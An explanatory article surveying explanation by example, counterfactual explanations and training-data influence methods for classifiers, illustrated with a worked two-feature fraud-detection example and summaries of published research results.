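# Explanation by example and counterfactual explanation for classifiers: how they are produced and what they reveal

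## What are explanation by example and counterfactual explanation?

Explanation by example and counterfactual explanation are two ways of explaining a single decision by a classifier. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "fraud" and "legitimate" for card payments or "tumour" and "healthy" for tissue images. An explanation by example shows a past case that closely resembles the current one and that the classifier put in the same class. A counterfactual explanation shows a close case that the classifier puts in a different class, so the differences between the two cases show what would have had to change. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The bank can point to an earlier customer with the same salary who asked for the same amount and was also refused.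 Or it can tell the applicant that it would have approved a slightly smaller loan.

People want such explanations because what a modern classifier learns from its training data (past cases with known outcomes) can take the form of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A similar case or a counterfactual has the same form as the case it explains, so a reader can compare one transaction with another, or one image with another, without knowing any machine learning.

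### A small fraud classifier

A classifier receives each case as a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe it. Suppose that a bank describes every card transaction by two features: the amount, *a*, and the merchant novelty, *n*, which measures how unfamiliar the merchant is to the cardholder. The bank standardises both, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 stands for an average transaction and 1.6 for one that lies 1.6 standard deviations above average. The classifier computes a score

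s = 1.5a + n − 2

and flags the transaction as fraud when s is above 0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability of fraud, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

The query case, the one whose classification needs explaining, is a transaction with a = 1.6 and n = 0.8. Its score is 2.4 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.2, which gives a fraud probability of 0.77, and the classifier flags it. The training data include these five past cases:

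| Case | a | n | What it turned out to be | Score s | Fraud probability | Classifier's output | Distance from query case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.9 | fraud | 1.60 | 0.83 | flagged | 0.22 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.1 | legitimate | 1.35 | 0.79 | flagged | 0.32 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | legitimate | −0.65 | 0.34 | not flagged | 1.03 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.4 | legitimate | −0.30 | 0.43 | not flagged | 1.52 |
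| E | 2.8 | 0.2 | fraud | 2.40 | 0.92 | flagged | 1.34 |

The last column gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For A it is the square root of 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.22. Without standardising, a difference of a few hundred euros would outweigh any difference in novelty.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's output switches from one class to another. In this example it is the straight line 1.5a + n = 2, with A, B, E and the query case on one side and C and D on the other. In a neural network the boundary can be curved and too complex to draw.

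Feature attribution, a better-known alternative to both kinds of explanation, gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. These scores are easy to work out for a classifier this simple. Compared with an average transaction, the query case's amount adds 2.4 to s and its merchant novelty adds 0.8. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, computes such scores for more complicated models. Attributions for images usually take the form of a heatmap over the pixels.

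### The kinds of example and the questions they answer

In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey explanations that use "natural" examples, meaning real cases from the training data. They classify these examples by how they relate to the query case and to the model, which gives five families: similar examples, counterfactuals and the closely related semi-factuals, influential examples, prototypes, and concepts. A concept is something that several images have in common, such as a tree's trunk or leaf, and a few image patches illustrate it.

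A similar example is a training case close to the query case that the classifier puts in the same class. It shows what else the classifier has treated this way. The nearest one here is A, a confirmed fraud for almost the same amount at an almost equally unfamiliar merchant. Seeing A gives a fraud analyst some reason to believe the flag. The next nearest is B, which the classifier also flagged but which was legitimate, so B is a reason for doubt.

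Sources differ on whether a similar example must have the same predicted class as the case being explained. Keane and Smyth, who speak of factual cases or "nearest like neighbors", require the class to match. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, call an example similar whatever its prediction. The two definitions first give different results when the analyst asks for three examples. Under the EUCA definition, the third is C, which the classifier let through, but if the class has to match, it is E. Poché and colleagues consider the looser practice a serious flaw, because a similar example should reassure the reader about the decision, and one with a different prediction confuses them instead. The stricter definition also keeps similar examples separate from counterfactuals, whereas C is both under the looser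 one.

A counterfactual answers the question of what would have had to be different. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, defines it as a case x′ that the classifier puts in a different class from the query case x, with the difference between the two as small as possible. If f is the classifier and d a distance, this amounts to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

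Guidotti deliberately leaves "as small as possible" undefined. The phrase can mean changing the fewest features or moving the shortest total distance, and these criteria can lead to different counterfactuals.

If the search for x′ is limited to real cases, the result is a native counterfactual. Warren, Smyth and Keane use this term in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* for pairs of existing cases on opposite sides of the boundary. The closest native counterfactual is the nearest unlike neighbour, which for the query case is C. The bank can also build a generated counterfactual by altering the query case. With merchant novelty held at 0.8, lowering the amount to 0.8 brings the score down to 0, so the classifier would not flag a transaction at (0.8, 0.8). That point is closer to the query case than C is (0.80 against 1.03) and differs from it in only one feature, rather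 than two. But somebody really made payment C, while a payment like the generated one might never occur. This hardly matters with two features but matters a good deal with a hundred thousand pixels. Poché and colleagues confined their survey to real cases largely because methods for generating images often failed to produce plausible ones.

An "unlike" neighbour can mean a case with a different label or one with a different prediction. *Naive CounterFactuals*, a documentation page for Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, introduces the nearest unlike neighbour as the closest training case with a different label, but the method it then describes compares the model's predictions. The two definitions pick different cases in the fraud data. B is labelled "legitimate" and is only 0.32 away from a transaction that the classifier calls fraud, so by label B is that transaction's nearest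 unlike neighbour. But the classifier flagged B too, so B doesn't show where the flagging stops. Explaining the classifier, rather than the data, requires comparing predictions.

An influential example is a training case whose removal would noticeably change the prediction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang framed this as a counterfactual question too, but the imagined change is to the training data rather than the query case. Measuring influence exactly would mean retraining the model for every case removed, which is far too slow, so they used a mathematical approximation. The most influential case can differ from the most similar one. Poché and colleagues point out that influence scores give more weight to training cases with a high loss, which are the cases the model fits badly. B is one of these, because the classifier gave it a fraud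 probability of 0.79 and it was legitimate. A is nearer to the query case, but the classifier fits A well, and B may have affected the output more, probably by holding the fraud probability down.

A prototype is a case, or a part of an image, chosen to show what a typical member of a class looks like. Different selection rules can produce completely different prototypes. Jin and colleagues define a typical example as the one with the highest predicted probability for its class. Among the flagged cases that is E, an enormous payment to a fairly familiar merchant. Another common rule picks the medoid, the case with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group, which among the three flagged cases is A. Most people would probably call A the more typical case and E merely the clearest.

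Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual tells the reader *why* the classifier decided as it did. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, hold that it does not explicitly do so and that it suggests how to get another outcome. Guidotti holds that counterfactuals are the only examples that do explain why, arguing that prototypes and influential examples belong to the query case's own class and so cannot show what separates it from the other class. That premise is too strong, since a training case of any class can be influential. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the word *why*. C and the point at (0.8, 0.8) help answer "why fraud rather than legitimate?", but neither reveals the formula that produced the score.

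### Where the two ideas came from

Explanation by example grew out of case-based reasoning, which solves new problems using known solutions to similar past ones. Aamodt and Plaza described its standard cycle in 1994: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Rudin and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), divide case-based techniques into those that use prototypes and those that use nearest neighbours. The classic nearest-neighbour method, which they trace to Fix and Hodges in 1951, lets the *k* closest training cases vote on the class of a new one. Such a system needs no separate method to explain a decision, because the retrieved cases are the actual grounds for it.

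Most classifiers do not consult past cases. The fraud classifier only multiplies, adds and subtracts. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 3 would have reached the opposite verdict on the query case, because B and C would outvote A. In a 1999 paper on the case-based explanation of "non-case-based" learning methods, Caruana and colleagues proposed presenting a neural network's prediction with the training cases that the network treats as most similar. They suggested comparing cases by the network's internal feature vectors instead of the raw inputs. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

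*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists "explanation by example" as a type of post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about a trained model without laying out how the model works. Lipton's example is a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because the model treats it as similar to certain other tumours. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) surveys work on "twins", which pair a neural network with a case-based reasoner that supplies the explanatory cases.

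The nearest unlike neighbour also predates its use in explanation. Belur Dasarathy had introduced the concept by 1991 for designing nearest-neighbour systems. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, turned it into a measure of confidence, which the system compares with a threshold set by the user to accept or reject its own decision. The intuition is presumably that a case close to an unlike neighbour is near the border between classes. Researchers in case-based reasoning later used these neighbours to find semi-factuals, cases noticeably different from the query case that still get the same class. Poché and colleagues found only one method, Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR, that showed the nearest unlike neighbour itself to the user as part of the explanation.

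Counterfactual explanation in its present form dates from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It came from a legal debate about whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that an organisation could give a useful explanation without disclosing the internal logic of its system. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that such a statement could help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

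The idea of the smallest sufficient change came from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed counterfactual statements in 1973 using the "closest possible world". Wachter and colleagues turned it into an optimisation problem that a computer could solve. They noted that a counterfactual describes what a system "believes", which may not match reality, and gave the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Similarly, lowering the amount to 0.8 would stop the fraud classifier from flagging a payment, but would not change whether the payment was fraudulent.

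The field grew quickly after that. Verma and colleagues collected 39 papers with algorithms for generating counterfactuals in 2020, and by about 2022 Warren and colleagues referred to more than 100 methods. "Inverse classification" is an older term for much the same task, and "recourse" adds the requirement that the person concerned could make the changes. Guidotti found that most of the methods generate synthetic cases by optimisation. Poché and colleagues, writing a year later, were surprised that so few researchers had tried real cases, which are plausible by definition.

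## How are similar training examples found?

To find similar examples, a tool measures the distance between the query case and each past case, then shows the nearest ones. The tool's builder must choose which cases it may show, which numbers represent each case, how to calculate distance from those numbers, how many cases to show, and which to leave out. These choices can change what an analyst sees even when the classifier and its decision stay the same.

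### From a pool of cases to the cases shown

The similar examples usually come from the training data. To judge from a past case whether the classifier is right, the reader has to know how that case turned out, but a bank doesn't always know whether a past alert was really fraud. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, advise showing unverified cases in a different colour.

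A search always returns something, even when nothing in the pool is much like the query case. Poché and colleagues warn that where training data are sparse, the nearest case may be too far away to be relevant. Without A and B, for example, the nearest flagged case would be E, at a distance of 1.34. Showing the distance next to the case would at least let users see how far away it is.

The number of cases to return is *k*. If *k* is 1, the analyst sees only A and misses B, the false alarm. A larger *k* gives the analyst more evidence but also more to read. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbours can be impractical as explanations when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, because the reader cannot tell which features matter.

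The last choice is which filter to use. The definition of a similar example requires filtering by predicted class, which leaves A, B and E. If the program instead keeps only cases whose true label is "fraud", the class that the classifier predicted for the query case, only A and E remain.

Filtering by prediction shows the analyst which similar payments the classifier also flagged, and their labels show how often it was right. Here, two of the three were frauds. Filtering by label shows which known frauds resemble the query case. That list would contain only frauds even if the classifier had flagged the query payment by mistake, so it leaves out B, the only one of the five cases that the classifier got wrong.

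The nearest case that passes the filter is not always the best one to show. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) describes work by Doyle and colleagues, who found that cases between the query case and the decision boundary are more convincing. A is not such a case, because it was a larger payment at a less familiar merchant than the query. An analyst could object that A was fraud because it was more extreme. A confirmed fraud with a smaller amount and a more familiar merchant than the query would support the flag better.

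### Four distances

The simplest is the straight-line distance already used for the five past cases:

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ).

This gives 0.224 for A and 0.316 for B. For tables that also contain categories, such as the merchant's country, Cummins and Bridge use a weighted average of the features' similarities. The similarity for a category is 1 if the two cases match and 0 if they don't. For a number, it is 1 minus the ratio of the difference to the feature's range.

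Neither formula takes any account of the classifier. If the bank replaced its fraud model with a completely different one, the raw distances would stay the same, and only the filter could change the result. One remedy is to multiply each difference by a weight wᵢ that expresses how much the feature matters to the model:

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ² (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ).

With the fraud classifier's weights, 1.5 for the amount and 1 for merchant novelty, A is 0.316 from the query case and B is 0.335. These weights nearly reverse the order because A differs from the query case mainly in amount and B mainly in novelty. If the weight on the amount were above about 1.63, B would be the nearest case.

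Another option is to compare feature attributions. If cᵢ(x) is the contribution of feature i to the output for case x, the distance is

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (cᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x′))² ).

The query case's contributions are 2.4 and 0.8, A's are 2.7 and 0.9, and B's are 2.25 and 1.1. The distances from the query case to A and B are again 0.316 and 0.335, because in a linear classifier each contribution is a fixed weight times a value. In other classifiers, the effect of a feature can vary from case to case. If a classifier ignored merchant novelty for amounts below 1.7 and counted it heavily above that, the query case and A would still be close in their raw features but far apart in their attributions.

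The last option is the distance in latent space,

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h(x) is the vector of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes from x. The fraud classifier has no such layers, but its score s can serve as a latent space with a single dimension. By that measure B is the nearest case. A payment at (2, 0.2) would be nearer still, at a distance of 0, because its score is also exactly 1.2, although it lies 0.72 away in raw features. Something similar can happen in the last layers of a real network, which tend to discard differences that don't affect the output.

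| Distance | To A | To B | To C | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.224 | 0.316 | 1.03 | A |
| Features weighted by 1.5 and 1 | 0.316 | 0.335 | 1.44 | A |
| Attribution vectors | 0.316 | 0.335 | 1.44 | A |
| Score s as a latent space | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.85 | B |

Poché and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on which approach is best.

### Weights from a local model

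Around 1999, Shin and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea began using feature weights from neural networks to retrieve cases. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* credits them as the first to explicitly pair neural networks with case retrieval for explanation. In one scheme, they set a feature to zero and measured how much the network's output changed. Most of their schemes were global, meaning one set of weights applied to every query case.

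Global weights fail when a feature matters for some cases and not for others. Nugent and Cunningham encountered this problem with a network that predicted blood alcohol levels. Body weight normally affects the level, but not for someone who has drunk nothing.

They solved this by computing new weights for each query case. The program makes many altered copies of the case, changing one feature at a time, and runs each copy through the network. It then fits a linear model to the results, making the copies closest to the query case count most. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature near the query case, and the program uses these sizes as weights in an ordinary nearest-neighbour search of the training data. The program uses the altered copies only to find the weights, so the user sees a real case. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals.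 For the fraud classifier, it would find weights in the ratio 1.5 to 1 around every query case.

In one example, the query case was a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, and the network predicted an alcohol level of 26. The retrieved case was a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. The program generated a short explanation that the second man's level was lower because he had drunk less and over a longer time. For somebody who had drunk nothing, the program correctly listed the amount as the only important feature.

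Nugent and Cunningham presented three such examples and judged them convincing, but they did not test them on users. The system predicted a number rather than a class, and they left classification to future work. In a later chapter, *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), they noted that simply supplying the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, and that users may not see why a case is relevant. Poché and colleagues object that building a synthetic dataset around each query case may not be practical for large numbers of queries or inputs with many dimensions.

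### Twin systems

In a twin system, a nearest-neighbour model supplies the explanatory cases, using the same dataset as the neural network and weights taken from that network. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) reports that a review of more than 25 years of work found fewer than a handful of papers that seriously examined which weights were best.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several weightings and proposed COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), which uses the attribution distance. An existing attribution method, such as DeepLIFT, estimates how much each feature contributed to the network's output for the class it predicted. COLE applies this method to the query and every training case, then finds the training cases whose contribution vectors are nearest to the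 query's. For images, it uses the latent features of a late layer instead of pixels. When only one layer of connections separates these features from the output, a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the predicted class, so a highly active feature contributes nothing if that weight is zero.

Kenny and Keane measured how often the nearest-neighbour model and the network predicted the same class for test cases. They reasoned that better weights would make the nearest-neighbour model imitate the network more closely. On seven tabular datasets, the average agreement was 0.911 without weights. Two kinds of global weights raised it to 0.944 and 0.949. Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model reached only 0.933, so local weights were not always better than global ones. The three versions of COLE scored between 0.979 and 0.990. The gains varied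 widely between datasets. Agreement rose from 0.812 to 1.000 on positions from the game Connect-4, but on census data the best version raised it only from 0.987 to 0.991.

In five tests on images, a search that used plain activations averaged 0.849 and COLE averaged 0.996. Activations did worst with the largest network, scoring 0.705 where COLE scored 0.984. COLE took about 6,600 seconds to prepare 60,000 images on a laptop. For each query, it then took up to 30 seconds to compute the query's contributions and less than 0.05 seconds to find the cases.

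These figures are good evidence that contributions track the network's predictions better than activations do, but they don't show that the retrieved cases are good explanations. Part of the agreement probably comes from COLE's design, because computing contributions to whichever class the network predicted is enough to push cases with the same prediction together. Kenny and Keane also removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, which in the fraud data would mean removing B. Every remaining label then matches the prediction, so it doesn't matter which of the two the filter uses. When they left these cases in, agreement fell, but the ranking of the methods barely changed. An analyst's tool should keep them because they reveal the classifier's mistakes.

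Later work has mostly extended the idea rather than replaced it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) widened the definition to include counterfactuals and semi-factuals, and allowed the second model to use the network's predictions instead of feature weights. The Xplique library now includes a version of COLE for a wider range of networks and attribution methods. According to DEEL's documentation page, *COLE*, the default version multiplies features by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. It returns one case unless the user asks for more.

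### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search can also replace the network's final decision. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs the search in every layer of a trained network and predicts from the neighbours' labels. It compares layer outputs by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. It uses hashing to avoid comparing the query case with every training case.

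For each possible class j, the method counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity of the class, α(x, j). The method then compares it with the nonconformity of labelled calibration cases, which the network did not see in training:

pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration cases with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration cases).

The prediction is the class with the largest p. That p is the prediction's *credibility*, and 1 minus the second-largest p is its *confidence*.

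Suppose a fraud-detection network has four layers and the search returns 75 neighbours in each, 300 in all. If 240 of them are frauds, the nonconformity of "fraud" is 60 and that of "legitimate" is 240. Suppose also that 90 of 750 calibration cases have a nonconformity of at least 60 and none reaches 240. The method then predicts fraud with a confidence of 1 but a credibility of only 0.12. The neighbours' labels clearly support "fraud" over "legitimate", but they are more mixed than is usual for the calibration cases.

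Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and traffic signs, with k set to 75. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. The method helped most with inputs that belonged to none of the classes. When they fed letters to the network for handwritten digits, the network's top probability averaged 33%, while the credibility averaged 6%. When the method contradicted a test label with high credibility, the label was sometimes wrong.

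To show how neighbours can help explain a prediction, Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". Among training images with that label, the ten nearest in the classifier's last hidden layer showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. After they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns. Earlier researchers had taken the error as a sign of racial bias, and Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the ball had also played a part. The crop is better evidence for this than the neighbours are, because it changed the input and the prediction changed with it.

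They also presented the method as a defence against adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong classification. Across three attacks and three datasets, the original networks classified between 0.7% and 27.1% of the altered images correctly, and deep k-nearest neighbours between 13.6% and 94.4%. An attack designed to make the first layer's output resemble that of another class still succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70% of the house numbers, though many of the altered images were also ambiguous to people. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) cites a theoretical result that an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier would need an impractically large k to approach the robustness of the best possible classifier.

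Kenny and Keane's criticism is more relevant to explanation. Like the plain search in their image tests, deep k-nearest neighbours compares activations without accounting for how much each contributes to the predicted class, so its neighbours may match the network's decision less well than COLE's do.

### The trust score

The distances to labelled cases can also give a single number for how far to trust a prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define the trust score as

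trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

The classes here are the true labels. A trust score above 1 means the predicted class is nearer. The classifier predicts fraud for the query case. The nearest fraud is A, at 0.224, and the nearest legitimate payment is B, at 0.316. The trust score is therefore 0.316/0.224 = 1.41, which is only weak support for the flag.

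Before measuring distances, the full method removes possible outliers by dropping a fraction of each class from its sparsest regions. B is a legitimate payment in an area where legitimate payments may be rare, so in a larger dataset the method might well remove it. The nearest legitimate payment would then be C, and the score would rise to 4.6. Using predictions instead of labels would also give 4.6, because the classifier counts B as fraud. A score calculated that way could never be used to detect mistakes like B. The score also depends on how distance is measured. With the features weighted by 1.5 and 1, and B still included, it drops to 1.06.

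Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when the number of features was low or moderate, but was less reliable with many features. For neural networks, distances in later layers generally worked better. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the features. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap, so a high score means that a prediction is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

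Weerts and colleagues object that a single number doesn't show which cases it is based on, so users cannot check it against what they know. An analyst who sees only "1.41" cannot tell that it depends on B. Researchers have since used the idea mostly inside other methods. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) introduced NeighborAgg, which combines a case's neighbourhood with the classifier's output and generally scored misclassified cases lower than the classifier's own confidence did. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) applies the trust score to classifiers that return a set of possible classes instead of one. The score stands in for the true class's position in the classifier's ranking, which is unknown for a new case.

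## Do the examples shown reflect what the classifier used?

A similar example can look convincing even if it had no effect on the classifier. If the bank deleted A from its training data and retrained the fraud classifier, the query case might well get the same fraud probability. A search of past payments would still return A, because it measures only resemblance. Researchers have responded by testing similarity measures, estimating how much each training case affected a prediction, and building classifiers that compare each input with stored examples as part of making a prediction.

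### Tests for similarity measures

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets three minimum requirements for any measure that ranks training cases by their relevance to a query case.

The model randomisation test uses the measure that selects examples to rank the training cases twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the measure doesn't depend on what the model learned. Distance between raw features always fails this test because it is calculated without the model.

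The identical class test requires the top-ranked training case to belong to the class the classifier predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, so cats and trucks, for example, might share a label. They trained a model on the merged labels and checked whether the top-ranked training case for a cat was another cat.

The tests used logistic regression and neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The last two columns give average success rates for some of the 14 measures.

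| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features, straight-line distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, straight-line distance | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

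The gradient of a case's loss shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Two cases have a high gradient cosine if training on either would move the parameters in the same direction. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure because it was the only one to do well on all three tests.

Only the randomisation test concerns fidelity to the model, and it is weak because a measure can depend on the model and still return cases that had no effect on the model. The other two tests check whether users would find the explanation plausible, and a tool can pass the identical class test just by filtering on class. Low scores therefore do not prove that influence functions fail at their own task, finding the cases that affected the prediction.

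### Influence functions and TracIn

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang estimate how a prediction would change if one training case were left out of training. Let the loss L(z, θ) measure how badly a model with parameters θ fits case z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over the n training cases. The derivation has four steps.

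1. Give one training case z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the case's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the extra weight moves the parameters by Δ, then ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small Δ, the first term is roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
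4. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the query case's loss gives the change in that loss. With q for the query case and ε = −1/n,

change in the loss on q after removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that removing z would increase the loss, so z helped the prediction. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data, so removing a case has a larger effect if few others constrain the model in the same direction. A large network's Hessian is too big to invert, so Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂) once per query and take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

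Influential examples can look nothing like the query case. When a neural network correctly classified a picture of a fish, some of the training images that had helped it most were of dogs. A search for similar examples with the same predicted class would normally leave out the dogs.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmissions from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The classifier then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The classifier's coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

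TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by following the training process. When a training step uses case z, it moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size. This lowers the loss on the query case by about η∇L(z, θ)·∇L(q, θ). TracIn adds up these reductions over every step that used z. Since replaying the whole of training is impractical, the usual version takes the sum over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

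TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(q, θᵢ).

Cases with positive scores are "proponents" of the prediction, and those with negative scores are "opponents". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the final one, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

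The fraud classifier has three parameters: 1.5, 1 and −2. The gradient of its loss on a case is (p − y) × (a, n, 1), where p is the fraud probability and y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. Suppose the bank saved only the final classifier and used a step size of 1. Taking the query case as fraud, as the classifier did, gives these scores:

| Case | Label | TracIn score | Gradient cosine |
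|---|---|---|---|
| A | fraud | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| B | legitimate | −0.79 | −0.99 |
| C | legitimate | −0.19 | −0.92 |
| D | legitimate | −0.24 | −0.69 |
| E | fraud | 0.11 | 0.92 |

B has by far the largest effect, and it counts against the flag. The gradient cosine ignores gradient length and ranks A first and E second. All the legitimate payments get negative cosines, which explains why this measure does so well on the identical class test.

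### How well the estimates match retraining

Removing a training case and retraining shows whether the estimated change matches the actual one. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

The estimates were much less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared estimated and actual rankings of the 40 most influential training images. For the digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the small network but only 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50. These networks used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without it, even the small network's correlation fell to 0.35.

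On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But retraining was itself unreliable there. Training for two more passes through the complete data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining from a new random start can lead to different parameters, the usual calculation adds a term that keeps the parameters near their current values, and training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. They argue that influence functions are good estimates of how the model would change if training gave less weight to one case while keeping the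 model's predictions close to the current ones. For explaining a classifier already in use, that may be more useful than the result of retraining.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that influence functions are less fragile than Basu and colleagues had suggested.

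Removing one case at a time can also miss the influence of similar cases. Garima and colleagues point out that if the training data contain near copies of a case, deleting one may change nothing even though together they matter a great deal. Adding up the individual estimates doesn't solve this. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that standard influence functions miss interactions between cases because they treat a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects.

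The best match so far comes from MAGIC, a method that calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used MAGIC to predict the resulting losses. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses measured after retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. This is strong evidence that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing several hundred images together, but it doesn't directly test the effect of removing one.

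MAGIC's accuracy depends on how the model is trained. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data to remove chance from retraining. Training must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the weight of a case have predictable effects, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a bank could hardly run one for every alert.

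Reliably measuring the effect of single cases also takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on the language model GPT-2 small that took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing just 50 examples, because the researchers averaged over 50 random seeds.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain what a model needed to learn. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then looked for those sentences among the ten ranked most influential. In their largest model, up to 86% of the top ten showed the pattern for one kind of grammar, but at most 30% did for another. For facts, the highest share was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France.

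A compressed version of the gradient cosine, the measure that Hanawa and colleagues had recommended, was the weakest of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared. Sindlinger and colleagues studied language models rather than the classifiers that Hanawa and colleagues used, and the tests measured different things. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a measure that finds plausible similar examples also finds the most influential ones.

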